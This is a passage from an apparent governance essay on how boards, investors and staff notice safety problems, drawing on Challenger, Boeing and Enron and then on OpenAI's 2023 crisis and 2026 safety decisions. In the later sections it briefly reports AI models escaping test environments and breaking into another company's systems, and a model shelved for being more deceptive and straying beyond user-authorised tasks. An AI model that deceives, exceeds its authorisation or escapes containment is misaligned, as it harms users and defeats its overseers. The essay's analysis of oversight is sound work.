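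| Temperature of the joints | Flights | Flights with O-ring damage |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F (17°C) or below | 4 | 4 |
| 66°F (19°C) or above | 20 | 3 |

If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage would be about 1 in 300. The engineers had the data for a much stronger case than they managed to make, but nobody had put it together.

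The Rogers Commission found that the people who made the final decision to launch Challenger did not know about the recent O-ring damage, the advice to wait for warmer weather or the engineers' continuing opposition. It thought they would very probably have postponed the launch if they had known. The spaceflight writer Teitel adds that the flight-readiness documents did not mention the O-rings. But the managers on the pre-launch call did know, and the commission concluded that NASA and Thiokol had come to treat the faulty joint as "an acceptable flight risk".

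### Normalization of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan found that the managers who approved the Challenger launch had mostly followed NASA's rules and believed the shuttle was safe enough to fly. She had expected to find that they risked seven lives to keep to a schedule, an explanation she calls "amoral calculation", but she rejected it in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, published ten years after the disaster. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* discusses her view along with others.

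Vaughan argues that they had learned to believe this through "normalization of deviance", a cycle that ran roughly as follows:

1. Engineers found damage that the design did not allow for.
2. They formally recorded it as a risk.
3. They analysed it and found a reason to think the joint would still hold.
4. They and their managers accepted that amount of damage as normal.
5. The shuttle flew and came back, which seemed to prove them right.

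The next time they found damage, they compared it with what they had already accepted, not with the original design. The signs were also less clear at the time than they look now. Flights with damage alternated with flights without it, engineers thought the cold of January 1985 was a freak event, and by late 1985 they had seen erosion so often that it no longer alarmed them.

They inferred too much from their earlier safe flights. If each flight had a 2% chance of disaster, 24 flights in a row would end safely 62% of the time (0.98²⁴). An AI lab that has released two dozen models without a catastrophe has similarly weak evidence that the risk from its next release is below 2%, and the evidence is even weaker if that model is more capable.

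This process resembles the "moral seduction" of auditors, but it can happen when nobody has money at stake. Heavier penalties might deter amoral calculation, in which a manager knowingly gambles, but they won't deter someone who believes the risk is acceptable. That person needs a fixed limit, or a colleague who did not take part in the earlier decisions.

Vaughan's account explains the years of flights before Challenger better than it explains the night before the launch. Boisjoly had not come to see the damage as normal. The managers on the call heard a specific warning from the people who knew the joint best, and they demanded proof that it was unsafe to fly instead of proof that it was safe. They may have thought the engineers were wrong, but they knew they were taking a risk that their own experts opposed.

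### What Boeing's directors heard

Two Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a single faulty sensor triggered software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down.

Democratic staff reviewed about 600,000 pages of records for the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). They blamed production pressure, secretive managers, a Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that was too close to Boeing, and engineers' faulty assumptions, including one about how quickly pilots would react. According to WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures*, managers had put countdown clocks in conference rooms, and Boeing had hidden the existence of MCAS from pilots. Boeing later settled a criminal charge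 of conspiring to deceive the FAA, so deception played some part in this case too, although prosecutors did not accuse the directors of it.

The congressional report concentrates on engineers, managers and the FAA. The best evidence about the directors comes from a lawsuit by Boeing's shareholders in Delaware, which drew on the board's minutes and emails. In September 2021 the judge let the case go ahead. She described a board that, on the shareholders' account, had arranged to learn very little about safety before the first crash:

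- No board committee was responsible for the safety of Boeing's aircraft.
- The directors did not discuss safety regularly, and no rule required managers to report on it.
- Managers' occasional reports contained mostly good news.
- Employees' safety complaints had no route to the board.

After the first crash, the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, took a week to write to the directors about it. Their first conference call about the crash, in late November, was optional. In February 2019 they postponed any investigation of their own. Ed Pierson, a former senior manager at the factory that built the MAX, later testified to Congress that he had written to the board that month about chaotic conditions at the factory. In April, after the second crash, the directors set up a committee to look into safety.

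Boeing's lead director, David Calhoun, later told reporters that the board had met very quickly after the first crash and had considered grounding the planes, but the records contradicted him. The judge thought his statements suggested that the directors knew what they should have done.

The judge had to assume at that stage that these allegations were true, and the case settled before a trial could test them. If they are true, the directors lacked information before the first crash because they had not asked for it. They may have taken safety for granted because Boeing's planes had a good record. That excuse is much weaker after October 2018, when they knew a new plane had crashed and accepted their managers' assurances about it.

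Directors with stock in the company had a motive to believe those assurances, but people without stock also let the planes keep flying. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if Boeing did not fix MCAS. The FAA judged that the planes could keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix.

### Directors' legal duty to pay attention

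OpenAI's and Anthropic's operating companies are Delaware corporations, so the law that shareholders used against Boeing's directors also applies to their directors. Under that law, shareholders can sue directors who never set up a system for learning about serious problems, or who set one up and then consciously ignored its warnings. The law goes back to a 1996 case about Caremark, a health-care company that paid about $250 million to settle claims over illegal payments to doctors. The judge in that case called this kind of claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win a case.

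For years, courts dismissed most such claims early. That changed with *Marchand v. Barnhill*, a case about the ice-cream maker Blue Bell, whose products caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) explains that a court may infer bad faith if a board made no effort to stay informed about something essential to the business. For an ice-cream maker, that means food safety. Blue Bell argued that it had followed food-safety regulations, but the court replied that this did not show the directors themselves were monitoring safety, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Bad Faith Monitoring on Food Safety Issues* (2019).

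The judge in the 2021 Boeing case applied the same reasoning to aircraft. The case then settled for $237.5 million, which the directors' insurers paid to the company. Boeing also agreed to create a permanent safety committee, appoint at least three directors with relevant expertise, and separate the roles of chief executive and board chair.

In January 2024, a panel called a door plug blew off a 737 MAX at 15,000 feet. Workers had removed four bolts to repair rivets and had not put the bolts back. Shareholders sued again, but this time the same judge dismissed the case (Zurn, 2026, *In re the Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*).

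The new safety committee had met at least 23 times in two and a half years, and the board had discussed safety at every meeting. The shareholders used this against the directors, and filled 95 pages with warnings from the directors' briefings. These covered inexperienced workers, defective parts from a supplier, repairs and poor record-keeping, all of which contributed to the accident. One problem was that workers were wrongly certifying manufacturing steps as complete. In 2023 managers reported that two years of work on this had "not yet show[n] meaningful improvement".

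Zurn called these "yellow flags". Directors are liable only if they know that they are failing in their duty, and even gross negligence is not enough. The warning must be so clear that ignoring it implies bad faith, and it must resemble the disaster that follows. She also distinguished breaking the law from ordinary business risk, which directors have wide freedom to judge. Skadden's *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* (2026) notes that the board had agreed to slow production for the sake of quality and safety. In *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, Yim, Cohen and colleagues read the ruling as making such claims harder to bring.

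A warning sign can be much less clear than that, and two years of false certifications at an aircraft factory were surely a warning sign. It seems fair not to make directors personally liable for failing to solve a problem that managers were working on, but winning the lawsuit does not show that the directors oversaw the company well.

The two Boeing rulings give directors a strong reason to set up a reporting system but a much weaker one to act on what they hear. Morrison Foerster's *Red Flags Everywhere!* (2026), a law firm's advice to boards about AI, recommends deciding in advance which incidents managers must report to directors and keeping minutes which show that directors asked questions and ordered action. A board that does this would hear much more than Boeing's did in 2018. But the minutes could protect directors in court even if their questions were poor. And where no law specifies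 how safe a model must be, a court might treat the decision to release it as ordinary business risk.

### The companies that didn't fail

When the engineers and managers discussed Challenger's O-rings, they looked only at the flights with O-ring damage. Studying only Enron, Theranos, FTX, Challenger and Boeing is the same mistake, because it leaves out organizations that didn't have such failures.

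Suppose that 80% of companies that suffer a disaster had boards that rarely discussed safety. Having such a board would be an important warning sign if only 20% of other companies had one, but if 80% of them did too, it wouldn't help us identify which companies are in danger. We can get the figure for companies that suffered disasters from case histories of failures, but even a large number of these histories won't give us the figure for other companies.

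In 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up because a piece of insulating foam had damaged its wing at launch. Foam had struck the shuttle on many earlier flights, and NASA had come to accept it, much as it had accepted O-ring damage before the Challenger disaster. But the 87 missions between the two disasters ended safely. Someone who studied only the disasters would conclude that normalization of deviance is deadly, and might not notice it at all by studying only the safe missions. Normalization of deviance probably did make disasters more likely, but we can't tell from two accidents by how much.

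The famous cases also over-represent frauds and spectacular accidents. Investigators could demand Enron's emails because the company had gone bankrupt amid suspicions of fraud. When a company quietly withdraws a dangerous product, or harms people without anyone tracing the harm back to it, the public rarely gets to read the board's minutes.

Case histories are still good evidence about what can happen and how. Enron's case is enough to refute the idea that an expert director will always catch a problem, because an accounting professor chaired its audit committee. Case histories can also show which step in a process failed. To find out how often boards of a certain kind fail, or whether a safeguard makes failure less likely, researchers need to compare companies with and without that kind of board or safeguard, regardless of whether they failed.

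### Why warnings look clearer afterwards

People who know how an event turned out tend to think the outcome was easier to foresee than it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. In a 1975 experiment, Baruch Fischhoff gave students a short description of an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and asked them to judge how likely each of four outcomes had been. Students who did not know the result gave a British victory an average chance of about 34%, while those who read that the British had won gave it about 57%. Students who read that the Gurkhas had won gave a Gurkha victory 38%, compared with 21% among those who did not know the result.

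Hindsight bias also affects how people judge precautions. In a 1995 experiment, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked participants about a city that could pay to reduce the risk of a flood. Of those deciding in advance, 24% thought the city should pay. Of those who learned that a flood had happened, 57% thought the city had been negligent not to pay. Warning people about hindsight bias made no significant difference.

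Boeing's second lawsuit shows how this can distort a real case. We now know that missing bolts caused the accident, so reports about repairs and record-keeping stand out. But the directors had also been reading about stray tools, debris left in aircraft, unapproved parts and retaliation against inspectors, and any of these might have seemed more urgent in 2023. Boeing's lawyers argued that if everything counts as a red flag, no single warning stands out.

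The best protection against hindsight is to rely on what people wrote before they knew the outcome. Thiokol's engineers advised against launching Challenger, and an accountant at Arthur Andersen objected to Fastow's partnerships more than two years before Enron collapsed. Hindsight cannot have influenced either warning, but it may influence which warnings we remember. Other engineers have presumably advised against launches that went ahead safely, and received little attention for it.

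### How AI labs differ from the fraud cases

Winecoff (2024) argues in *What Today's AI Companies Can Learn from the Fall of Enron* that Enron's culture contributed as much to its collapse as its criminals did, and that AI companies could repeat some of its mistakes. Enron gave critics little protection, and its executives hired people who thought as they did. Both problems can occur without fraud. But AI labs differ from Enron, Theranos and FTX in ways that weaken some of the lessons.

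One difference between the labs and Theranos is that the labs publish warnings about their own products. Anthropic told its investors that AI might be catastrophic, and OpenAI disclosed the sandbox escape of July 2026. Elizabeth Holmes did not tell Theranos's investors that its blood tests might be dangerous. Advice about catching liars, such as phoning Pfizer to check a report, is therefore less relevant to a lab than it was to Theranos.

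But a general warning does little to help a director decide about a particular model. Enron's directors saw "accounting scrutiny" listed as a risk of the first Raptor and approved it anyway. People may also get used to warnings they hear every day, as engineers got used to O-ring damage. Directors still need to ask which tests a model failed, who objected to releasing it and what happened to each objection.

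Many people at AI labs also took their jobs because they were worried about AI. This gives them a reason to look for danger that most of Enron's staff lacked, and it should partly offset the influence of their shares. If so, the laboratory experiments and the fraud cases may exaggerate how much these people overlook.

Still, noticing a problem is not enough to prevent an accident. Boisjoly and his colleagues found the danger and argued against the launch, but nobody on the call told the people in charge about their objections. Worried employees at AI labs also need a way to reach someone who can stop a release, without going through managers who disagree with them.

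Their shared worries could also mislead them. Winecoff warns that people with the same ideology may miss the same problems. Staff watching for a model that deceives its makers might pay too little attention to ordinary computer security. And if they believe the world is safer with their lab in the lead, they have an unselfish reason to think its next model is ready, much as charities had an unselfish reason to trust Bankman-Fried.

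AI experts often disagree about what counts as a danger sign, and this weakens the comparison more than any other difference. Any laboratory specialist would have known that Theranos's failed quality checks were a bad sign. There are no comparable standards for judging a model's misbehavior in an artificial test. Some researchers would treat the misbehavior as evidence of what the model might do in the real world, and others would attribute it to the test. A director who sides with the second group might be biased or might be right. If a disaster followed, the first group's view would look obvious in hindsight.

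People are harder to blame for missing a danger when experts disagree about it, but the disagreement also makes the danger easier to miss. When the evidence is ambiguous, as it was in the motorcycle lawsuit, people with a stake in the answer can more easily choose the one they prefer.

A lab can reduce that room by deciding, before it runs a test, what result would stop a release, and by requiring the team that wants to release the model to show that it is safe. Thiokol's engineers proposed their temperature limit the night before a launch, when agreeing to it meant an immediate delay, but they could have proposed it a year earlier, after they found the soot.

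## What the boards and investors of AI labs have known and done

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with it. He returned as chief executive within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted him out lost their seats. For more than two years, outsiders had to work out what had happened from leaks, interviews and a summary of a law firm's findings. In spring 2026, several of those involved testified in a lawsuit by Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs a rival.

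The jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted the verdict and dismissed his claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*, so the trial did not settle who was right about Altman. Musk's lawyers also had reason to call witnesses who distrusted Altman. But these witnesses testified under oath, and one of the most critical still owned a large stake in OpenAI.

### What the directors said they had not been told

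The job of OpenAI's nonprofit board was to oversee the for-profit company that the nonprofit controlled. Its six members were Altman, his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, and the independent directors Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner.

Their best-known complaint concerns ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in November 2022. Toner said on a podcast in 2024 that the board had learned of the launch on Twitter (Fortune, 2024). She repeated this under oath and added that it had not surprised her, because she was "used to the board not being very informed about things" (Lopatto, 2026). Shivon Zilis, also a director at the time, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about the lack of communication, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*. Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children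 with him, so she is not a neutral witness, but McCauley made the same complaint.

Altman may not have been hiding ChatGPT's release from the board. If he thought it was a minor experiment, he might have seen no need to mention it. OpenAI presented ChatGPT as a research preview, and INSEAD Knowledge's *OpenAI's Crisis Is Yet Another Wake-Up Call* describes its mass adoption as probably unexpected.

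A dispute about a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, bears more directly on safety. OpenAI had an internal deployment safety board that reviewed risky releases. According to Particle News, Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, testified that Altman had not been truthful about whether a new model needed this review. According to a news report carried by SarkariForms, McCauley testified that Altman had wrongly said OpenAI's legal department had told him GPT-4 Turbo could skip the review. The directors had heard this story second-hand in 2023, but Murati's testimony was a first-hand accusation.

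The directors had other reasons for distrust:

- Toner said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the few formal safety processes OpenAI had, and had not told it that he owned the company's start-up investment fund.
- McCauley said that Altman had lied to another director by claiming she wanted Toner off the board. Toner had recently published a paper that implicitly criticised OpenAI's approach to safety, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.
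- Zilis was worried about a proposed deal with Helion Energy, a company in which Altman had invested.

Altman denied being dishonest. When Musk's lawyer asked whether people Altman had done business with had called him a liar, Altman replied, "I have heard people say that", according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. He had told the Senate in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI, but admitted at the trial that he had an indirect stake through the start-up investor Y Combinator, Tech Brew reports.

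If the directors' account is right, their main problem was that they lacked information, and they had noticed this. Enron's directors, by contrast, received troubling information and were content with it.

### Evidence that nobody checked

Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, wrote the main document against Altman, a 52-page memo that accused him of "a consistent pattern of lying". According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, which records his sworn account from October 2025, Sutskever sent the memo to the independent directors after they asked him for supporting screenshots. He sent it in a form that would disappear because he worried it would leak. He did not send it to Altman because he thought Altman "would just find a way to make" the board's discussions "disappear".

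Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. He waited until most of the directors were "not obviously friendly with Sam", which became true only after several others had left. He had serious concerns but kept quiet about them because he did not expect his colleagues to agree. This suggests that a board's membership affects what its members are willing to say to it.

The evidence in Sutskever's memo was weaker than the memo's length suggests. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. The memo repeated her account of what Brad Lightcap, another executive, had told her about Altman's departure from Y Combinator, but Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. He also did not ask Jason Kwon, the executive whose opinion about the GPT-4 Turbo review Altman had allegedly misreported, and he did not know whether the model had gone through the review. When asked why he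 had not spoken to the people he named, he said it had not occurred to him.

He testified that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", and that he thought the board had rushed because it was inexperienced. The directors had a reason to act quickly and secretly, because each extra interview would have made it more likely that Altman found out and organised his defence. But they could have asked one or two of the named witnesses, or hired a lawyer to do it, and they would then have had stronger evidence to show the staff.

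### How Altman came back

The directors had the legal power to fire Altman, but they could not prevent his return. Brockman resigned the same day. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer at the time, had received almost no notice. By 20 November it had offered jobs to Altman and Brockman, and 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, denied at the trial that he had demanded Altman's return. He said Microsoft wanted clarity from the board and was preparing to hire OpenAI's staff if necessary, according to *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026). Even if Microsoft wanted only stability, its offer made the staff's threat to leave credible, because they could keep their colleagues and their income. Other investors reportedly tried to reinstate Altman, including Sequoia Capital, which had lost about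 $214 million on FTX a year earlier.

The employees had money at stake because the firing threatened a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. But their reaction is not clear evidence of motivated blindness, because they had not seen the memo and the board told them very little. Many admired Altman, and Toner said that others feared retaliation if they did not support him. The letter shows how much power the staff had, but it doesn't show how they would have weighed the evidence if they had seen it.

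Murati and Sutskever are a better test because they knew the evidence. Murati had supplied much of it, and during the crisis she texted Altman, "Sam this is very bad", Fortune (2026) reports. Yet she supported his return because she thought the company might fall apart. Sutskever also changed sides and signed the letter. In his deposition, he said that destroying OpenAI at that point would definitely not have been consistent with its mission. Both apparently thought that acting on the accusations would do more harm than leaving Altman in charge, and neither seems to have decided that the accusations were false, so they seem to have knowingly accepted a risk.

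Sutskever, who at the trial put his stake at about $7 billion, testified that he had not been worried about losing his equity. He may be right about his motives, but his testimony is weak evidence because people in the experiments on company valuations were poor judges of how their role had affected them.

The independent directors held no shares and saw the company very differently. Sutskever recalled that when executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, Toner answered that this could be consistent with its mission. He also remembered a call that weekend about merging OpenAI with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over. He said the other directors were "a lot more supportive" of this than he was, but the talks ended almost at once. Directors who could consider either outcome might have seemed reckless to employees. A board that is willing to sacrifice the company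 for safety needs to explain why to the people who would be hurt by it.

### What WilmerHale found

As part of the settlement, OpenAI commissioned an investigation. Two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, chose the law firm WilmerHale to run it, according to OpenAI (2023). The lawyers conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024, OpenAI published a summary of about 400 words and restored Altman to the board.

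The law firm WilmerHale concluded that OpenAI's previous board had accurately described its reasons for dismissing Altman and had acted within its authority. But it also found that the board had not made a full inquiry or let Altman respond, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal". That last finding does not establish that he had been honest, and a board can reasonably dismiss a chief executive even when his conduct does not require it.

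WilmerHale also found that the decision "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security". This finding and the later testimony about GPT-4 Turbo can both be true, though they seem to conflict. The directors might not have feared GPT-4 Turbo in particular but still have lost trust in a chief executive who they believed had misrepresented a safety review. Without reliable reports from him, they could not have known whether the next model was dangerous. Piedmont Exedra reports that David Schizer, an expert witness on nonprofit boards, testified that a board cannot accept a chief executive who skips a safety review and falsely says that none was required. He was assuming that Musk's lawyers could prove those facts.

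OpenAI has not released a full report of WilmerHale's investigation, and there may not be one in writing. Without the evidence behind the summary, outsiders can't tell how WilmerHale weighed Murati's account against Altman's. Taylor and Summers had joined the board under the deal that brought Altman back, so they had a reason to hope the deal had been right, though Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt their independence.

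### What the safety committee has done since

In November 2025, O'Brien asked Zico Kolter whether the Safety and Security Committee had ever halted a release. Kolter declined to answer because the committee's work was confidential. Six months later, he testified that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, according to the trial transcript quoted by Not For Private Gain. He said its requests for more data had held up a model on many other occasions, and that nobody had resisted.

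This is the best evidence that a lab's board does more than receive reassuring briefings. But Kolter did not say which models the committee had delayed, for how long, or why. He could have meant a two-day delay to finish a test or a three-month delay over a dangerous ability. The lack of resistance might mean that managers respect the committee, or that it has never asked them to give up much.

The committee also has far fewer people than the organisation it oversees. Kolter told the court that about 200 people at OpenAI worked on safety in May 2026 (Lopatto and Field, 2026). The OpenAI Foundation had hired its first full-time staff only that March, mostly to give away money. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization". That is an odd description of a body that can halt a release,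 though he was answering a question about research staff, so it may be unfair to read it as his view of oversight.

In November 2025, all of the committee's four members except Kolter also sat on the company's board. Paul Christiano's appointment in September 2026 added a second member without a seat on that board, about seven weeks before OpenAI's agreement with the attorneys general required one. If the other members stayed the same, the directors who sat on both boards still had a three-to-two majority.

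### Who slowed down Astra?

We don't know who made OpenAI's decisions in August and September 2026, so we can't use them to judge the committee's influence. On 7 August, the company said it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" in its unreleased model Astra and slowed the model's development, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It then paused parts of its training for two weeks, the first time it had paused development over safety, according to Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

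OpenAI kept its largest planned training runs on hold even after the two-week pause, and it expected the new safeguards to add about 20% to the computing needed for some parts of training. Under the new rules, automated monitors must alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. If staff can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes, they must stop the run. These rules leave people less room to explain a warning away.

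OpenAI adopted the safeguards after its models had broken into another company's systems in July and the news had become public, though it said they were not a direct reaction to that incident. A company blinded by its interests would not have adopted them voluntarily. But because the July incident was already public, the episode is good evidence that OpenAI can respond to a publicly known problem and weaker evidence about how it treats one that only insiders know of.

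Executives announced these measures and cited the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had said the committee would oversee its investigation of the July incident, but this does not show that the committee ordered the pause. In May, OpenAI published a second, narrower framework to comply with state and European law, and California can fine the company for breaking it. Not For Private Gain points out that this second framework omits the Preparedness Framework's rule on stopping development at the critical level. Directors who wanted to keep that rule would therefore have to insist on it themselves.

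In August, OpenAI also dissolved its Preparedness team and gave separate groups responsibility for cybersecurity and biological risks. Brockman said this would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", according to Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*. He could be right, since safety specialists who work beside a model's developers may see problems sooner. But they may also come to share the developers' deadlines and loyalties, which biased people in the experiments even without extra pay. A director could also no longer get an overall view of catastrophic risk from one team. OpenAI has not said whether it consulted the committee.

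In late September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). According to the *Wall Street Journal*, the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks users had authorised. OpenAI released a different version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

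This is the clearest case of a lab giving up a product because of an unwelcome result in its own tests. The explanation came from management, so the credit may belong to the staff who ran the tests and the executives who accepted the results. It is unclear from Jain's statement whether the committee pressed for the decision or merely heard about it.

### What people at Anthropic could learn and block

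No event like the 2023 crisis has shown the public how Anthropic's board operates. The prospectus Anthropic filed in October 2026 describes who holds which powers, but not how they have used them.

| Group | How they learn about a safety problem | What they can block |
|---|---|---|
| Directors | Reports from managers, and questions of their own | A release, by overruling or replacing the chief executive |
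| Trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Mainly from the leaders they advise | No release directly, but they choose most of the directors |
| The seven co-founders | Those who are executives can see almost everything | Most proposals that go to a shareholder vote |
| Public shareholders | The prospectus, company accounts and the news | Almost nothing |

The trustees could replace the directors if they thought the directors were ignoring a danger. This power is important but slow. The trustees would first have to know about the danger, and a model might be released before new directors joined the board.

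Delaware law also lets public shareholders inspect a company's board minutes if they can give a credible reason to suspect wrongdoing. Boeing's shareholders found out this way how little its directors had discussed safety. Inspection helps to establish, after a disaster, what a board knew. It is less useful beforehand, because shareholders usually need evidence of a problem to get the documents.

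OpenAI's experience is also a reason not to rely too much on formal powers. In 2023, Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board, and neither Microsoft nor the staff had a vote on who ran the company, but together they got the board's firing of Sam Altman reversed within five days. Anthropic's founders and investors cannot vote out the directors whom the trust elects, but if those directors fired a popular chief executive, employees could still threaten to leave, and a rival or a cloud-computing company could offer to hire them.

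### What investors gain and what they ask

OpenAI's valuation rose from $86 billion in late 2023 to $852 billion in March 2026. Earlier investors' holdings grew by less than that, because the later figure includes $122 billion of newly raised money and selling new shares shrinks their portion of the company. They still made large gains on paper. Microsoft's stake of about 23% is worth roughly $200 billion at the March valuation.

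Investors in AI labs examine what they are buying. Michael Wetter, who led Microsoft's corporate development, told the jury about its review of the 2021 and 2023 OpenAI deals. Lawyers asked him about contracts and Musk's donations, so his testimony does not show how closely Microsoft looked at safety. Microsoft had a right to approve some of OpenAI's transactions. After the 2023 crisis, it also took a non-voting observer seat on OpenAI's board. It gave up the seat in July 2024 and so lost a regular way to learn what the directors were hearing.

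Some of the labs' shareholders are also their suppliers. SoftBank, Nvidia and Amazon have each invested more in OpenAI than Microsoft has, according to evidence that Microsoft presented at the trial. Nvidia sells the chips used to train models, and Amazon and Microsoft rent out computing power. A long pause in training could reduce both the value of such an investor's shares and its sales. But a supplier has little reason to oppose safeguards that need 20% more computing, because they would increase demand for what it sells.

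Several of OpenAI's directors are in a similar position. Taylor runs Sierra, which builds chatbots on OpenAI's models. D'Angelo runs Quora, whose chatbot service Poe is a major OpenAI customer, and Adebayo Ogunlesi's investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres. These ties give the directors a reason to want new models quickly. But a model's failures also hurt the companies that use it, so a director who runs such a company may be quicker to ask about reliability than about dangers to other people. Commercial ties also don't settle how a director will act, as D'Angelo showed when he voted to fire Altman in 2023.

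Research on venture capital, the business of investing in young companies, gives some reason to doubt that investors will find safety problems. Gompers, Gornall, Kaplan and Strebulaev surveyed 885 venture capitalists for *How Do Venture Capitalists Make Decisions?* (2020). The investors' firms spent an average of 118 hours examining each company they invested in and called about ten references. The investors tended to rank the management team above the product or technology. That may be a sensible way to pick companies, but investors who chose a company because they trusted its founders' judgement will find it harder to question that judgement later.

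Venture investors may also prefer more risk than founders do, because a fund earns most of its profit from a few enormous successes (Broughman and Wansley, *Risk-Seeking Governance*, 2023). Suppose a fund puts $10 million into each of 20 companies. If they all play safe and double in value, the fund ends up with $400 million. If they all gamble, 19 might fail while one grows fiftyfold, leaving the fund with $500 million. The fund would prefer the gamble, even though 19 of the founders would lose their companies.

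A shareholder can lose no more than the shares are worth, even if the company does far more damage than that, so shareholders have less reason to guard against the largest harms. This argument applies more to a fund with many small stakes than to Microsoft, which has tied its own products and reputation to OpenAI's models.

### Have investors pressed for more safety?

In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder worried about AI risk, gave OpenAI a $30 million grant, and Open Philanthropy's head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board to gain some influence over safety. Because the money was a grant, Open Philanthropy had no shares to protect. In December 2023, a shareholder proposal at Microsoft's annual meeting for a report on the risks of AI-generated misinformation failed with about a fifth of the votes. The proposal concerned misuse of AI in general, not whether a particular model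 was safe.

Musk, who gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years, has pressed it harder than any other funder. His lawsuit revealed much of what the public knows about OpenAI's board. But he owned a competing lab while he was suing, and the judge remarked that "despite these risks" he was creating a company "in the exact same space".

These cases are too few to show that investors make labs safer, and two of the three involve donors. Investors may also raise concerns in meetings that nobody reports. In the one crisis whose details are public, the investors who acted wanted the chief executive back, and there is no sign that they first asked to see the evidence against him.

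### What outsiders still cannot tell

The sworn testimony is about 2023. For the decisions of summer 2026, the public has company announcements and journalists' reports, which contain little about the directors. Four gaps matter most:

- When the Safety and Security Committee first heard that models had been escaping their test environments. OpenAI staff had seen signs of this by May.
- Which releases the committee delayed, and why.
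- What its contract with the company lets it veto. OpenAI has not published the contract or explained which decisions count as "safety and security".
- Whether it approved a training technique that, according to rumours cited by Not For Private Gain, made Astra cheaper and more capable but harder to monitor.

The first gap is the most serious. If managers told the committee in May and it did nothing, the directors accepted a risk or failed to understand it. If nobody told them until July, the fault lies with whoever decided that they did not need to know. The directors might also have chosen not to ask. A few pages of dated minutes would probably show which happened.

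OpenAI could publish some of this without revealing trade secrets, since a date or the length of a delay would not help a competitor. Its agreement with the attorneys general requires it to report publicly each year on progress towards its mission, and that report would be a natural place for this information. Outsiders know even less about Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, because their directors have not had to testify in a lawsuit about a comparable dispute.

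## What employees of AI labs have noticed and reported

Employees of AI labs have told the public much more about safety than the labs' directors have. Until May 2024, people who left OpenAI and criticised it could lose shares they had already earned.

### What silence was worth

Labs usually grant employees equity that vests, or becomes theirs to keep, over several years. In October 2025 Reuters reported that current and former OpenAI employees had sold about $6.6 billion of shares in a single sale. The *Wall Street Journal* later reported that the company's stock pay that year averaged about $1.5 million per employee. A few very large packages raise that average. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that competition between labs pushed pay for the most sought-after researchers into the hundreds of millions of dollars. A typical employee gets far less, but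 the shares may still be most of what they own.

Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, revealed OpenAI's exit agreements on 17 May 2024. The agreements prohibited former employees from ever criticising the company or admitting that this prohibition existed. Departing employees who refused to sign could lose their vested equity. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had resigned that April, refused. He told the *New York Times* that his equity was worth about $1.7 million, the great majority of his wealth.

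Altman wrote the next day that he had not known about the threat to vested equity, that he should have known, and that OpenAI had never carried it out. Piper then published company documents from April 2023, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take equity back. His signature doesn't prove that he was lying, because chief executives sign many documents without reading every clause. Within about a week of Piper's first article, OpenAI released most former employees from their promise of silence and dropped that promise from its standard exit papers. It also promised not to cancel anyone's vested equity, and Kokotajlo kept his shares.

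OpenAI never took anyone's shares, but that is a weak defence, because the company had no need to carry out the threat if it kept people quiet. Someone with $1.7 million at stake who thought there was a one in five chance of losing it faced an expected loss of $340,000. They would bear all of that loss, while most of the benefit of a useful warning would go to other people.

The agreements are the clearest evidence that a lab's employees had a financial reason to stay silent about what they had noticed. But outsiders can't tell how many of the people who signed had a serious warning to give, and some probably had no complaint.

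### The "Right to Warn" letter

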